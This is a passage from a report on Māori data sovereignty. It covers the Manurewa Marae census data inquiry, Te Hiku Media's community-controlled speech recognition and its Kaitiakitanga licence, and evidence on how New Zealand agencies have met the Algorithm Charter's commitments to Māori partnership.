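The case of Ngāti Apakura shows why control over categories matters. Its people were scattered and absorbed into neighbouring iwi, and the 2023 census didn't list it as an iwi, yet 300 people wrote it in. Scoop's *Ngāti Apakura And Stats NZ Partner To Reconnect Whānau Through Data* (2026) reports that Stats NZ is now helping the iwi to design surveys, manage data and analyse the results in a two-year programme. The iwi also wants a place on the official list. If the programme works, the iwi will have records that don't depend on whether the census lists it.

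### Census forms at Manurewa Marae

To avoid another failure in the 2023 census, Stats NZ set the same 90 per cent response target for Māori as for everyone else. By 24 March, more than two weeks after census day, it estimated that only 58 per cent of Māori had returned their individual forms, against 76 per cent of the general population. The agency made a $5 million deal with Te Pou Matakana, a Māori-run charity that commissions family services, to arrange visits to 10,000 Auckland households and aim for 50,000 forms.

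Eight partner organisations did the work. One was Manurewa Marae, a Māori community centre in South Auckland, which had a target of 1,800 households. Workers visiting households could offer families $100 grocery vouchers, and the marae paid its workers $100 for each household they helped. The visits also covered health support and electoral enrolment, including switching to the Māori electoral roll.

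Stats NZ gave Te Pou Matakana the addresses of homes that hadn't fully responded. The lists contained no names or ethnicities, but Stats NZ knew the charity would combine them with its own records to find Māori households. That made the lists personal information, and the contract included safeguards for them.

Stats NZ did not properly carry out the most important of those safeguards, according to the Public Service Commission's *Inquiry into how government agencies protected personal information* (2024). Every worker was supposed to sign a certificate of confidentiality, which creates a lifelong duty and makes a breach a crime. Stats NZ staff dropped the requirement without the Government Statistician's knowledge, apparently because they confused the certificates with training. Staff also never finished the privacy assessment. One employee questioned combining datasets as early as 4 May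 2023, and others later reported that there were completed forms at the marae, but managers largely ignored these concerns.

In mid-2024 former marae workers publicly alleged that census data had been used to help the election campaign of Te Pāti Māori, a political party. The marae's chief executive at the time of the census had since won a seat for the party. The marae and the party's president denied the allegations.

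Neither of the two inquiries that followed established that anyone had misused the data. The Public Service Commission could not decide that question under its terms of reference. It found that Stats NZ's safeguards were insufficient, which created a risk of improper use. It also found that the agency should have considered possible conflicts of interest, but made no finding that a conflict existed.

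RDC Group, which Stats NZ had hired, thought it "more likely than not" that workers had brought unsealed envelopes back to the marae and photocopied some of the forms. It also found that some information in the charity's database probably came directly from census forms. The marae said that, to its knowledge, nobody had copied any forms. It later acknowledged that it should have handled completed forms better, but continued to reject the claim of misuse.

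On 2 October 2025, police announced that they had found "insufficient evidence to establish criminal culpability for corruption". The Serious Fraud Office agreed that there were insufficient grounds for a criminal investigation into serious or complex fraud. According to NZ Police's *Joint statement* (2025), one important obstacle was the legal need to show that an official had been involved in using or disclosing the information. RNZ's *Police find 'insufficient evidence' to prove corruption at Manurewa Marae* (2025) reported that police said they were not investigating other possible offences related to the marae.

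The Privacy Commissioner's inquiry was still under way at that point. It included the questions of whether the marae kept census data separate from other personal data and whether people received enough information about how the marae would use their details, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Two reports show privacy must be at the heart of trust*.

The government's response affected both sides of the contract. Stats NZ apologised, and its chief executive, Mark Sowden, decided not to seek reappointment. The Public Service Commission (2025) asked four agencies to suspend new contracts with the marae, Te Pou Matakana and Waipareira (the trust that led the partners) until the agencies could show that the contracts were fit for purpose. Existing contracts continued, but Māori organisations risked losing future work partly because officials had failed to apply their own safeguards.

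Te Pou Matakana defended the loose supervision, telling the inquiry that the contract called for a "for Māori, by Māori" approach, that autonomy was central to this, and that it was consistent with Stats NZ's duties under the Treaty. The argument has some force, since a decision right means little if the government supervises every step. But the people who filled in the forms were mostly Māori too. The law required them to answer, and control by a Māori organisation didn't automatically give them any control themselves.

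It was therefore unclear who held the right. The agreement called Stats NZ and Te Pou Matakana "shared custodians", which left open what the marae, iwi or families could decide. Prosecution also offered little remedy. Without signed certificates, nobody could commit the offence of breaching one, and by the time of the inquiry Stats NZ believed it was too late to bring charges anyway.

The inquiry found a similar gap in the controls on covid vaccination data, which health agencies had shared with Te Pou Matakana. The agreements restricted how the charity could use the files, but officials said no controls applied once its staff had downloaded them. Health New Zealand stopped supplying the data in June 2024 and still had no satisfactory assurance that the charity and Waipareira had complied. Without an audit, the government couldn't prove a breach, and the organisations couldn't easily show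 that they had complied. An iwi that licensed recordings to an AI company would have the same difficulty proving a breach unless it had a right to inspect how the company used them.

### Research data that nobody can find

A people can't exercise a right over data it doesn't know about. Brown, West and colleagues (2026) argue in *Data Findability, Governance, and Community Engagement for Māori Research Data Sovereignty* that Māori are normally in this position with research data held by New Zealand's universities. According to the paper, the universities have no means of tracking this data in their own systems and so "have no idea what data they have".

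Suppose a linguist recorded elders in the 1990s, stored the files on a department server and then retired. If the catalogue entry names only the linguist and the year, the elders' iwi won't find the files in a search, and the university won't know whom to ask when a colleague wants to train a speech model on the recordings. The university's ordinary rules would then apply by default.

Brown and colleagues want catalogue entries to record where data came from, which Māori groups have an interest in it, and on what conditions others may use it. A university could then check for restrictions before releasing anything. They also want Māori-led governance and lasting relationships with communities, because a label only helps if somebody has the authority to set its terms. Listing the recordings without enforcing the conditions could even make unwanted use easier.

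Their paper is conceptual, and they didn't survey universities or count lost datasets, so the claim that universities have no idea what they hold is probably too sweeping. But they cite a 2023 report on New Zealand research data, which found that researchers often failed to manage data as expected and that Māori data frequently fell short of Indigenous governance standards. The Havasupai case shows how poor visibility can keep a community from learning how its data is used, since the tribe found out about the other studies only because a member happened to attend a talk.

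### The limits of case reports

These cases are not a representative sample, because scandals are much better documented than routine successes. The Manurewa allegations produced two long reports, a police file and a Serious Fraud Office review, while a committee in Ontario that turns down an unsuitable project may produce only a line in its minutes. A count of published cases would therefore make Indigenous control look riskier than it is.

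The evidence of success has the opposite bias, because much of it comes from the organisations involved. Stats NZ announced the Te Whata release, and the account of Ngāti Apakura's programme relies on the iwi's general manager. Neither had much reason to dwell on problems. Even a thorough investigation's findings may not apply more widely. RDC Group warned that its findings about Manurewa Marae could not be taken to reflect the other seven partners.

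The Auckland contract also had no comparison group. It brought in about 40,000 extra forms, and 77 per cent of people of Māori descent responded to the 2023 census, according to RNZ (2025). The response appears clearly better than in 2018, but Stats NZ had also increased its work with iwi and local communities and spent more on marketing to them, while a cyclone and floods made collection harder. Its own staff might have collected many of the same forms if they had made extra visits with $100 vouchers. To isolate the effect of Māori-led collection, Stats NZ would have needed similar neighbourhoods where its own staff had the same money, time and incentives.

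## AI systems built under community control

Many Indigenous organisations have to negotiate with a government or university that holds their people's data. Te Hiku Media, the Māori broadcaster that turned down offers for its recordings, has largely avoided this by developing AI itself. It collects speech, trains models on it and decides who may use them.

### How Te Hiku got its recordings

Te Hiku began as a radio station in 1990 and belongs to five iwi in New Zealand's Far North. *Teaching the machines to speak* (Harley, 2025) describes a 2013 meeting where elders passed resolutions to nurture the region's Māori language and to use new technology to keep it alive.

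The elders wanted the station's archive online, but the big platforms required uploaders to sign over some of their rights. Te Hiku therefore built its own platform, Whare Kōrero ("house of speech"), Lee writes in *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language* on Nvidia's blog. The platform holds about 1,000 hours of speech from native speakers, some born in the late 19th century. About 20 Māori radio stations use it.

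Transcribing all this by hand was slow, so in 2016 Te Hiku started work on software to do it. A speech recogniser learns from recordings paired with correct transcripts. An easy way to make these pairs is to have people read set phrases aloud, since the transcript already exists. Te Hiku explained the project to elders and invited them to the station to read. Their recordings were the kind of speech it most wanted to transcribe, but it needed more of them, as well as recordings of children and second-language learners.

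In 2018 Te Hiku asked the public for recordings through an online campaign called Kōrero Māori ("speak Māori"). Early on, Keoni Mahelona, who leads Te Hiku's technical work, told the Northern Advocate that the campaign had brought in an hour of recordings and that a good model would need about 200. Te Hiku then ran a competition with a $5,000 grand prize. In ten days about 2,500 people made some 200,000 recordings, a total of 310 hours, according to MIT Technology Review's *A new vision of artificial intelligence for the people* (2022). On average, each person recorded about 80 phrases, or seven minutes of speech, though one educator, Te Mihinga Komene, recorded 4,000.

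Komene told the magazine that Te Hiku had promised to act as guardian of the recordings, but that "you still own your audio". The prize presumably helped too. Contributors came from around the country, so many were trusting an organisation in which their own iwi had no share. They may each own their recordings, but in practice Te Hiku decides for all of them which companies can use the collection.

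### Accuracy, and a release that the language specialists held back

The usual measure of a speech recogniser is its word error rate, which is the number of words it gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. One mistake in a ten-word sentence gives a rate of 10 per cent.

In *Indigenous ASR*, Mahelona and Jones (2020) call the model they built from the campaign's recordings the first automatic speech recogniser for Māori. Published error rates for the early models conflict. A talk abstract from the University of Cambridge gives 14 per cent, while Leoni, Steven and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies*, report a fall from 27 to 10 per cent. The 14 and 27 per cent figures probably come from different tests. Leoni and colleagues, who all work at Te Hiku, used sentences that the organisation had compiled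 for testing. While the error rate fell, Te Hiku increased its training data from about 400 to 5,000 hours and also switched to a newer type of model, so the improvement can't be credited to the extra data alone.

Lee puts accuracy at 92 per cent for Māori and 82 per cent for speech that mixes Māori and English. The article *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (May 2026) gives the same figures.

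Te Hiku doesn't release a model on its error rate alone. Three or four engineers review the numbers, two or three language and data specialists read the transcripts, and then they all meet. Leoni and colleagues describe a case in which this review made a difference. Their existing model lost text when a second person started to speak. They compiled an hour of radio news with frequent changes of speaker to test for the fault. They also made new training examples by joining recordings of different people. The next model handled changes of speaker better, and its error rate fell.

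It had also become worse at the local dialect. Far North speakers often pronounce "wh" as "h", so *whakarongo* (to listen) sounds like "hakarongo". Earlier models had spelled such words correctly, but the new one wrote *whakamua* (forward) as "haka mua", which is gibberish.

The specialists would not accept this, and the team held the model back. The specialists would accept another new fault, a confusion between the tense markers *ko* and *kua*, because the resulting sentences were still grammatical. The team suspected that 930 hours of added English had taught the model to write every "h" sound as "h". They added about 90 hours of regionally varied speech from Kōrero Māori and more than 500 hours of synthetic speech that switched between languages. The spelling fault went away, but because the team made both changes at once, it's hard to tell which one fixed it.

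A developer that looked only at the average score would have released the model. The specialists had a real say over deployment and correction, and they used it to act on a fault that few outsiders would have noticed. But they are Te Hiku employees, and their power depends on the organisation continuing to work this way. At the time, nine of the 11 people on the data science project were Indigenous.

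### The Kaitiakitanga licence

Outsiders can use Te Hiku's tools and data under its Kaitiakitanga License. *Kaitiakitanga* means guardianship, and Te Hiku uses the idea in place of ownership. The organisation says most Māori lack the resources to benefit from freely available technology, so opening up all its tools and data would let others digitally colonise them again.

There are several versions of the licence. Te Hiku Media's *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License* covers a service through which other developers can send audio to its models. Te Hiku Media's *Kaituhi Kaitiakitanga License* covers its transcription website. Kukutai (2024), in *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data*, describes how access works. The main terms are:

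- *Guardianship*: Te Hiku remains the guardian of the tools, and users only get access to them.
- *Who may use them*: people whose intentions fit Māori customs and values. Anyone who wants the developer service must sign a legally binding agreement. Te Hiku gives priority to Indigenous communities and their supporters, as it explains in Te Hiku Media's *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* (2022).
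- *Banned uses*: surveillance, tracking, mining Māori data, building collections of Māori text or speech, and anything else that conflicts with Māori data sovereignty. Using the transcription website to build Māori language models is also a violation.
- *Users' own recordings*: whoever uploads a recording remains its guardian and decides whether Te Hiku may use it to improve its services.
- *Benefits*: organisations that want data must agree to pass any benefits back to Māori, according to *Provocation* (2024), a paper on inclusion in generative AI.

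Rongo, a pronunciation app, has different terms. Recordings stay on the user's phone unless the user shares them. A user who shares recordings makes Te Hiku Media their guardian, and Te Hiku may then train its models on them for purposes that fit the licence's values and help the language.

The licence is much vaguer about what ends a permission. A banned use would breach the signed agreement, and Te Hiku could presumably then cut off access. That is easy when the model runs on Te Hiku's own servers, but harder with Rongo, which runs its speech software on the user's phone.

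Te Hiku says the licence will "evolve", so it can ban new kinds of misuse as they appear. But someone who contributed recordings in 2018 has to trust that later versions will be just as protective.

No court appears to have ruled on the licence. If a company signed the agreement and then used the service for surveillance, Te Hiku would have an ordinary claim for breach of contract. Its position would be much weaker against a company that never signed. Kukutai points out that Māori lack enforceable intellectual property rights over knowledge they own collectively.

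### Why the licence could not stop Whisper

OpenAI did not need Te Hiku's permission to build Whisper because it found more than four times as much Māori audio on the web as the 2018 campaign had collected. A licence works by attaching conditions to access, so it could not constrain a company that already had access to audio from elsewhere.

In their critique, Mahelona and colleagues described a single model transcribing many languages as "ground-breaking," but they questioned where Whisper's data came from. They also wondered why Whisper had attracted so little notice when many critics were attacking image generators for copying artists' work.

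*Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages* (Chandran, 2023) reports that OpenAI did not respond to a request for comment, and quotes only a general statement from the company's website about working with industry leaders and policymakers to make AI trustworthy. There seems to be no direct public answer to who gave permission.

Te Hiku also experimented with Whisper. According to a summary of the critique on the website Best of AI, Mahelona and colleagues trained it further on recordings they managed and found that it performed significantly better and added punctuation. They still refused to use it in a public service because of the ethical problems and the possible harm to Indigenous languages. If the summary is accurate, the experiment suggests that their recordings would be valuable to OpenAI.

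Other broadcasters, schools and families have put Māori speech online. If any of them wanted to act against OpenAI, they would first have to find out whether it had used their recordings.

### Other projects in 2025 and 2026

At the University of Waikato, master's student Kingsley Eng and his supervisor, Te Taka Keegan, have built a synthetic voice that speaks the Waikato-Maniapoto dialect of Māori. *University of Waikato AI voice project backs Māori-led 'sovereign AI'* (Te Ao Māori News, 2026) reports that a language expert from the region recorded about 2,200 sentences for the voice. Google funded the work with an unsolicited, unrestricted grant.

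Even people close to the speaker struggle to tell the synthetic voice from her own. Whoever controls the weights could therefore make a convincing imitation of her say anything, so she has a personal interest in the model besides the one she shares with other speakers of the dialect. Keegan wants the people, not the university, to hold guardianship. A Wellington company, Catalyst IT, has donated hosting and computing power for a year. After that, the guardians will have to find another donor or pay for the servers themselves.

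Mila, the AI institute in Montreal, supports First Languages AI Reality (FLAIR), a project on speech recognition for North America's Indigenous languages. Its lead architect, Michael Running Wolf, has worked on languages in which one long word can express a whole English sentence, so a recogniser can't simply learn a list of common words. A set of speaker biographies from Mila describes communities' ownership of data as one of his aims, but does not state who holds FLAIR's weights.

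The same biographies describe two other projects. Danielle Boyer, an Anishinaabe inventor, designed SkoBots, wearable robots that teach the endangered language Anishinaabemowin. They run locally and use data that community members wrote. In Nunavik, in northern Quebec, the Inuit-led Ai! Project works on language technology under what Mila describes as community control.

In August 2026 Toitū AI, founded by Dan Te Whenua Walker, announced a partnership with Te Puna Ora o Mataatua, a Māori health and community services organisation, to explore uses of AI in housing, health and family services. Waatea News' *Māori-Led AI* quotes Walker's aims, including protecting Māori knowledge and data, but gives no terms for doing so. If the partners adapt a commercial model, its developer may keep the weights. People identifiable in health and housing records could also reasonably want a say of their own.

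In *IKTRACE*, by contrast, Inuit partners had a say over the concepts but not the models. They worked with Carleton University researchers on nine categories for finding Indigenous knowledge in 417 public documents about the Arctic. The researchers report using closed-source models through other organisations' online services. Academics who work closely with Indigenous communities checked samples of the results, and the researchers plan to have communities check them later.

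| Project | Data | Weights | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Te Hiku's speech models | Te Hiku, as guardian | Te Hiku, apart from software on users' phones | Te Hiku's engineers and language specialists |
| Whisper | OpenAI | Anyone who downloads them | OpenAI |
| Waikato-Maniapoto voice | University team, with guardianship meant for the people | Same intention; Catalyst IT provides the computers | Not specified |
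| FLAIR | Community ownership is an aim | Not specified | Not specified |
| SkoBots | Written by community members | Run locally; legal control not specified | Not specified |
| Toitū AI partnership | Protection is an aim | Not specified | Not specified |
| *IKTRACE* | Public documents, sorted by jointly developed categories | Outside providers, by the researchers' account | Researchers, who have put the datasets online |

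A community that joins one of these projects should want written answers to fill the gaps in the table before it hands over any recordings. The gaps don't mean that outsiders control the projects.

Storage is getting more attention. *Indigenous storage network offers Māori online data sovereignty* (Mathieson, 2026) reports that Te Kāhui Raraunga, the iwi leaders' data trust, is planning a network called Te Pā Tūwatawata where Māori organisations can keep their data. *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge* (Hill, 2026) reports that people at Papawai Marae are considering how to recover data about their land and water and host it on their own land. Both projects would give Māori possession of data in OCAP's sense, but training a model on that data would also require processors and engineers.

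### Does refusing outsiders leave a language poorly served?

A Māori speaker might well want Siri to understand Māori, whatever Te Hiku thinks of Apple. New Zealand's government wants a million people to speak basic Māori by 2040, and they will expect their phones to work in the language. Keegan acknowledges that the big companies have billions of dollars and hundreds or maybe thousands of engineers. Te Hiku says it is too small to answer every request about its licence. If it keeps the best recordings away from large developers, their products will probably be worse at Māori, and individual speakers will be worse off because of a decision they didn't make.

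Te Hiku's best reply is that its own model works. Waatea News' *Peter Lucas Jones ranked with AI elite* (2024) reports that it outperforms similar attempts by major technology companies, but gives no figures for the companies' models. Whisper's low translation score for Māori can't be used for the comparison because it doesn't measure transcription. A fair comparison would need someone independent to run both models on the same recordings, including dialect speech. Until then, the evidence supports the more modest claim that a community with a good archive can build a very usable recogniser. The "wh" episode also gives reason to expect such a community to catch mistakes that outsiders would miss.

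Te Hiku built a transcription service, but it hasn't shown that it could build a general-purpose chatbot, which would cost far more. It also had advantages that most small language communities lack, including three decades of recordings and a seven-year government-funded project, Papa Reo. That project is partly meant to help smaller communities build their own tools, and Lee reports that Native Hawaiians and the Mohawk have started similar speech projects.

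Contrary to the objection, refusal also doesn't keep outside developers away, since anyone can already download Whisper and use it on Māori. Because of Te Hiku's refusal, speakers miss out only on the improvement that its recordings would have made to other companies' models, though the experiment with Whisper suggests that this could be considerable.

Communities can also work with large companies without selling them data. Te Hiku trains its models on eight Nvidia processors, using Nvidia's open-source software. Google's grant to the University of Waikato was unrestricted. Tukaki (2026) reports in *Google Maps Learns to Speak Te Reo Māori with Greater Accuracy* that Google has also worked with the Māori Language Commission to improve how Google Maps pronounces Māori place names. But the commission is a state body, so its cooperation isn't the same as consent from the iwi whose places the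 app names.

### Self-government, not a shared decision

Te Hiku has more control over an AI system than any of the data agreements or principles give a community, because it is the developer. This is self-government rather than co-governance. Te Hiku needs no rule for breaking deadlocks with OpenAI or Google because neither company has a vote on its models, but it also has no vote on theirs.

Communities that build their own AI systems still depend on outsiders for money and chips. Peter-Lucas Jones, Te Hiku's chief executive, wants a network of small, Indigenous-owned computing centres that run on renewable energy. This would reduce communities' reliance on commercial cloud services, but it would not give them any say over models that other people build.

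The closest example of a shared decision is the set of conditions on archive recordings in RNZ's *Media collaboration to develop Māori language tools* (2024), which announced a project involving Te Hiku. Nobody may profit from access to the recordings or reuse them beyond what the parties agreed. The material must already have been broadcast, without restrictions. The finished tools must also be reviewed to check whether they handle dialects better and transcribe names accurately, particularly names no longer in use. A community could ask an outside developer for the same kind of review, which would be much more useful if the developer couldn't release the model until it passed.

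## Audits and surveys of what public bodies did

Te Hiku controls its speech models because it builds them. Māori do not have that control over the algorithms that government agencies build or buy, but many agencies promised to involve Māori when they signed the Algorithm Charter, a voluntary code that Stats NZ launched in July 2020. There is little evidence on whether they kept that promise, and most of it suggests that agencies made more progress on listing their algorithms than on sharing decisions about them.

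### What the Algorithm Charter promises

data.govt.nz's *Algorithm charter for Aotearoa New Zealand* lists 29 signatories, including the police, Inland Revenue and the Ministry of Health. Each agrees to rate its algorithms on a grid, with the likelihood of unintended harm on one side and the severity of that harm on the other. The agency does the rating itself and concentrates on the algorithms with the highest risk. It makes six commitments:

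- *Transparency*: explain clearly how algorithms inform decisions.
- *Partnership*: embed "a Te Ao Māori perspective", meaning a Māori world-view, in the development and use of algorithms, consistent with the principles of the Treaty.
- *People*: engage with people who have an interest in an algorithm, and consult those it affects.
- *Data*: understand the data's limits, and identify and manage bias.
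- *Privacy, ethics and human rights*: have peers regularly review algorithms for unintended consequences, and act on what they find.
- *Human oversight*: name a contact for public inquiries, offer a way to challenge decisions, and explain what part humans play in them.

The Charter's partnership clause doesn't give Māori a seat, a vote or a right to refuse. An agency could claim to have met it by asking a Māori employee to comment on a design, while an iwi might read it as a promise to make decisions jointly. The Charter also says it can't fully address Māori data sovereignty.

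Te Mana Raraunga, a network of more than 100 Māori researchers, practitioners and entrepreneurs, anticipated the problem in its *Submission on the Review of the Draft Algorithm Charter*. It asked what embedding a Māori perspective meant and how anyone would monitor it. Agencies would set up their own accountability processes, with no independent oversight and no redress when someone found bias. The network mainly argued that a voluntary charter could not protect Māori rights. It wanted regulation, with Māori data governance at all levels, and free, prior and informed consent as the preferred basis for all government use of data.

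Stats NZ strengthened some of the wording. The network had complained that the draft didn't refer directly to the Treaty, and the final partnership clause does. But the Charter stayed voluntary, with no sanctions and no formal process for monitoring compliance.

### The first-year review

Stats NZ hired the consultancy Taylor Fry to examine the Charter's first year. For data.govt.nz's *Algorithm Charter for Aotearoa New Zealand Year 1 Review* (2021), two consultants interviewed officials from 14 agencies, chosen as the most likely to have high-risk algorithms. They also interviewed ten outside experts, including specialists in Māori data, and read agencies' documents. They sent questionnaires to other agencies, but did not report how many replied.

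Stats NZ's terms of reference excluded the Charter's wording, its voluntary status and any evaluation of outcomes. The consultants could therefore report what agencies said they had done, but not whether Māori were better off.

Nearly everyone Taylor Fry interviewed supported the Charter. Agencies had made reasonable progress on listing their algorithms and rating the risks, but few had applied specific commitments to specific algorithms. Some had appointed Māori data specialists or consulted individual iwi about algorithms, but many others did not know what the partnership clause required in practice. Agencies also kept turning to the same small group of Māori experts, often without paying them. Taylor Fry suggested reminding agencies to involve Māori at the start of the design process, which implies that some had left it until later.

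No agency complained that the Charter stifled innovation, and most signatories thought it placed little burden on them. These findings are less reassuring because the signatories had not done enough of the work the Charter called for. Some officials thought the risk grid was too easy to "game", and some believed another agency had underestimated the risk of an important algorithm.

The consultants scored their suggestions from 1 to 5 for importance and for ease. An oversight body got 4 for importance but only 1 for ease, and a public register of algorithms got 4 and 2. Some of the experts suggested compliance audits, modelled on the record-keeping audits that agencies must undergo. These audits would not be binding, yet they also scored 1 for ease.

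### No published impact assessments

In *Re-Engineering NZ Govt Guidance for Trustworthy AI*, Bocacao, Knott and Lensen (2026) sorted Taylor Fry's suggestions into seven groups and looked for public evidence of progress. Two groups were complete, two showed progress that came mainly from outside the agencies in charge, and three showed none. The results, which also appear on Bocacao's website, johnielb, are dated January 2025 but include checks from as late as December 2025.

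The most substantial result was a toolkit for algorithm impact assessments, released in December 2023. An agency first answers threshold questions about whether a system could materially affect people and, if it could, completes a full assessment. Two years later, no agency had published a completed assessment. Agencies that had introduced AI tools had assessed only their effects on privacy, according to Bocacao and colleagues. An agency could complete a privacy assessment without asking whether a system works as well for Māori as for others, or whether any iwi had agreed to it.

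They also found that the main progress on guidance for working with Māori was Te Kāhui Raraunga's own AI framework. The government had appointed an expert panel on AI, but it had no oversight powers. The government had also promised a central AI register by 2027. In December 2025, a search for "algorithm" on every signatory's website found only one agency-wide list, from the Ministry of Justice. That is probably an undercount, since Taylor Fry reported in 2021 that the police had published a list of their algorithms.

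The paper draws on Bocacao's master's thesis. He works for the state accident insurer, which is a signatory, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate the scheme's failures. But a search of public documents can't rule out assessments that agencies completed and did not publish.

Canada's federal directive on automated decisions requires agencies to publish their impact assessments, but doesn't require them to include an Indigenous perspective. New Zealand asks agencies to include one, but doesn't require them to publish their assessments. A First Nation might therefore learn more about a Canadian system than an iwi could about a New Zealand one, but would have no guaranteed role in designing it.

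Bocacao and colleagues don't think government AI needs new legislation. They point out that under the Official Information Act 1982, people can ask for the reasons behind a decision that affects them personally, and the agency has to explain how it reached its conclusion from the facts. This would help a Māori applicant turned down by an algorithm, but it would do less for an iwi that objected to the whole system, because the right to reasons doesn't extend to general policy decisions. Te Mana Raraunga's case for regulation therefore still has force.

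One signatory, the Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment, abandoned work on an AI policy in March 2026, as Pennington (2026) reported from official documents in *MBIE abandons AI policy in same month AI expansion recommended*. The ministry had asked staff for their views, and they had raised concerns about governance, risk assessments and Māori data sovereignty, but it didn't tell them it had dropped the policy. In March it also received a recommendation to expand AI "across all common processes".

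### How many agencies have staff and definitions

Karaitiana Taiuru, the Māori ethicist who regards data as a natural resource, put the same questions to 39 public bodies through official information requests. They comprised 31 government departments, six Crown agents, the police and the Independent Children's Monitor. Taiuru (2025), in *Developments, cultural appropriation/taxation with Māori in AI and Data Governance*, gave these results:

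| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| How do you define Māori data? | 16 had no definition; 10 had their own; 5 used Te Kāhui Raraunga's; 8 relied on other documents or labels |
| How many staff work on Māori data? | 28 had none; 9 had the equivalent of 47.5 full-time staff between them; 2 did not answer |
| Do you have a data strategy or policy? | 24 had one; 3 were developing one; 11 had none; 1 withheld the information |
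| Does it recognise Māori and Treaty rights? | 16 of the 24 strategies did; 8 did not |

Public bodies must answer such requests or give a legal reason for refusing, so the survey largely avoids hearing from only the keenest organisations. Of the 37 that answered the question on staff, about three-quarters had nobody assigned to Māori data. One body had 15 of the 47.5 positions. An agency with no staff time for the subject could still consult iwi, but would probably struggle to keep track of what they had agreed to.

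Only three bodies were trying to use the Māori Data Governance Model, and one of them said it was largely not applicable to its work. Taiuru also reports that no local council had implemented Māori data governance, but doesn't say how many councils that finding is based on.

According to ARANZ's *A practical framework for implementing Māori AI and Data Governance and Sovereignty* (2026), an announcement of a talk by Taiuru, most government bodies lack a working definition of Māori data. In the 2025 figures, however, 23 of the 39 had some kind of definition. Both can be true only if definitions such as an outdated government document or a list of iwi don't count as working definitions. Taiuru also promotes his own framework and criticises several rival ones, including the Model, so he isn't a neutral judge of which frameworks work.

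Taiuru also found that, of 85 iwi with web addresses ending in iwi.nz, 62 hosted both their email and their website content, including membership databases, overseas. Many iwi would fall short of OCAP's standard of possession too, perhaps because overseas services are cheap and convenient.

### Policies that recognise Māori rights

Te Puni Kōkiri, the Māori development ministry, told a requester that it had a working definition very close to the Model's and a data strategy with provisions for Māori data sovereignty. Neither the definition nor the strategy specifies who decides when an iwi objects to a use of its data.

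The Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade went further in its 2024 strategy, which describes data as a taonga over which Māori retain sovereignty and sets up a governance group to bring a Māori voice into decisions. The group's one external adviser came from Te Puni Kōkiri, another part of the government. The strategy lists recognising Māori rights to decide how the ministry collects, stores and uses Māori data as a next step, but it has no procedure for an iwi to exercise those rights.

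Two years later, someone asked the ministry what it had done about AI. In Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *OIA 31093* (2026), it pointed the requester to a published list of its AI systems and to its privacy assessments. It refused the rest of the request on the ground that the information did not exist. The missing records included:

- any analysis of an AI system under the Treaty
- any engagement with iwi, hapū or Māori organisations about AI
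- any document on whether its AI systems used Māori data
- any algorithm impact assessment.

The ministry has signed the Charter. Its officials may have had unrecorded conversations, but this is the clearest evidence that an agency can have a strong policy on Māori data and not apply it to AI.

The national museum, Te Papa, gives Māori a more definite role. Its AI policy makes the chief executive and the Māori co-leader jointly responsible for meeting the museum's obligations. Staff must take account of Māori data governance and of Mana Taonga, the museum's principle on Māori interests in its collections, in decisions about AI. The museum's board approves and oversees the policy, and no iwi can veto a use of AI. If staff wanted to train an image model on photographs of carvings, the co-leader could object inside the museum, but the iwi whose ancestors made the carvings could only try to persuade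 the museum. In the posted copy of the policy, the approval date and tick boxes were still blank.

### What official guidance asks for

Agencies without their own policy can use the government's guidance on generative AI, which recommends considering the possible effects on Māori and whether any Māori data is tapu. dns.govt.nz also suggests exploring regular engagement and, "where sensible, shared decision-making with iwi Māori". This is one of the few official references to shared decisions about AI, but the agency decides when sharing them is sensible.

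The guidance includes an example in which an official wants to use a public AI system to prepare a presentation about Māori. The official should find out whether the material is Māori data, check the system's terms, and consider not using the system if still unsure. Questions go to a manager or the IT team. These steps would prevent some careless disclosures, but none of them involves contacting an iwi.

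The Ministry for Regulation's *Official information request* (2026) confirms that "no specific Māori expertise" went into writing or reviewing its AI guidance for regulators. The ministry explained that the guidance was high-level and that it referred readers to other sources on Māori data and the Treaty.

The government's guidance on Māori data requires nothing of businesses, and its AI advice for businesses doesn't fit well with its advice for agencies. A chapter of Bocacao and colleagues' white paper, *The GCDO’s PSAIF and RAIG are not currently a unified guidance framework*, finds that the guidance for agencies draws too little on the Charter and the later business guidance.

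### The Human Rights Commission's proposals

In August 2026 the country's independent Human Rights Commission proposed a more demanding system. Its *AI and Digital Technologies* (2026) makes two main recommendations, both based on human rights and the Treaty: that the government develop a long-term strategy for digital infrastructure, including AI, and that it develop a national approach to assessing and reducing AI's risks. Unlike the Charter, the national approach would cover private companies as well as public bodies.

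The commission also wants Māori involvement in governance and oversight, a national register of public-sector algorithms, and impact assessments when agencies buy digital systems. It wants both individuals and groups to be able to complain. Collective complaints would be particularly valuable to iwi, which can't rely on the Privacy Act.

The commission's standard requires that Māori have at least "meaningful influence" over how AI systems are governed and used. This is more than consultation but less than a joint decision, and there is no deadlock rule. In a foreword, the commission's Indigenous rights partner, Dayle Takitimu, goes further and argues that the Crown is legally obliged to engage with Māori on AI. She cites a High Court ruling that officials must exercise a statutory power affecting Māori interests in accordance with the Treaty, even if the statute doesn't mention it. A court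 could perhaps set aside a decision made without any engagement, but a duty to engage would not let Māori make the decision themselves.

### The audit that nobody has done

Nearly all of this evidence comes from agencies describing themselves. Inland Revenue's *Algorithm Charter for Aotearoa New Zealand*, for example, reports that the department's governance programme covers the charter's commitments. The programme may well be good, but the department is reporting on its own compliance. Taylor Fry relied heavily on interviews with officials and named no iwi organisation among its interviewees. The American audit of health data was more convincing because the auditors also asked the tribal centres whether they had received the data.

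A proper audit of the Charter would examine the files on a sample of high-risk algorithms. The auditors would ask the Māori groups concerned when they first heard about each system, what they asked for, and what the agency changed. The most informative cases would be those where Māori objected, because an agency can easily claim partnership when everyone agrees. Neither Taylor Fry nor Bocacao and colleagues describe a case in which Māori objections stopped a government algorithm.

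The findings also come from a single country, New Zealand, which is unusual in combining a founding treaty, an organised network of Māori data experts and an information law that let Taiuru question 39 public bodies. Agencies in a country without these might do less for Indigenous peoples, and outsiders would find it harder to learn what the agencies had done.

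## Whether a refusal or correction can be enforced on a trained model

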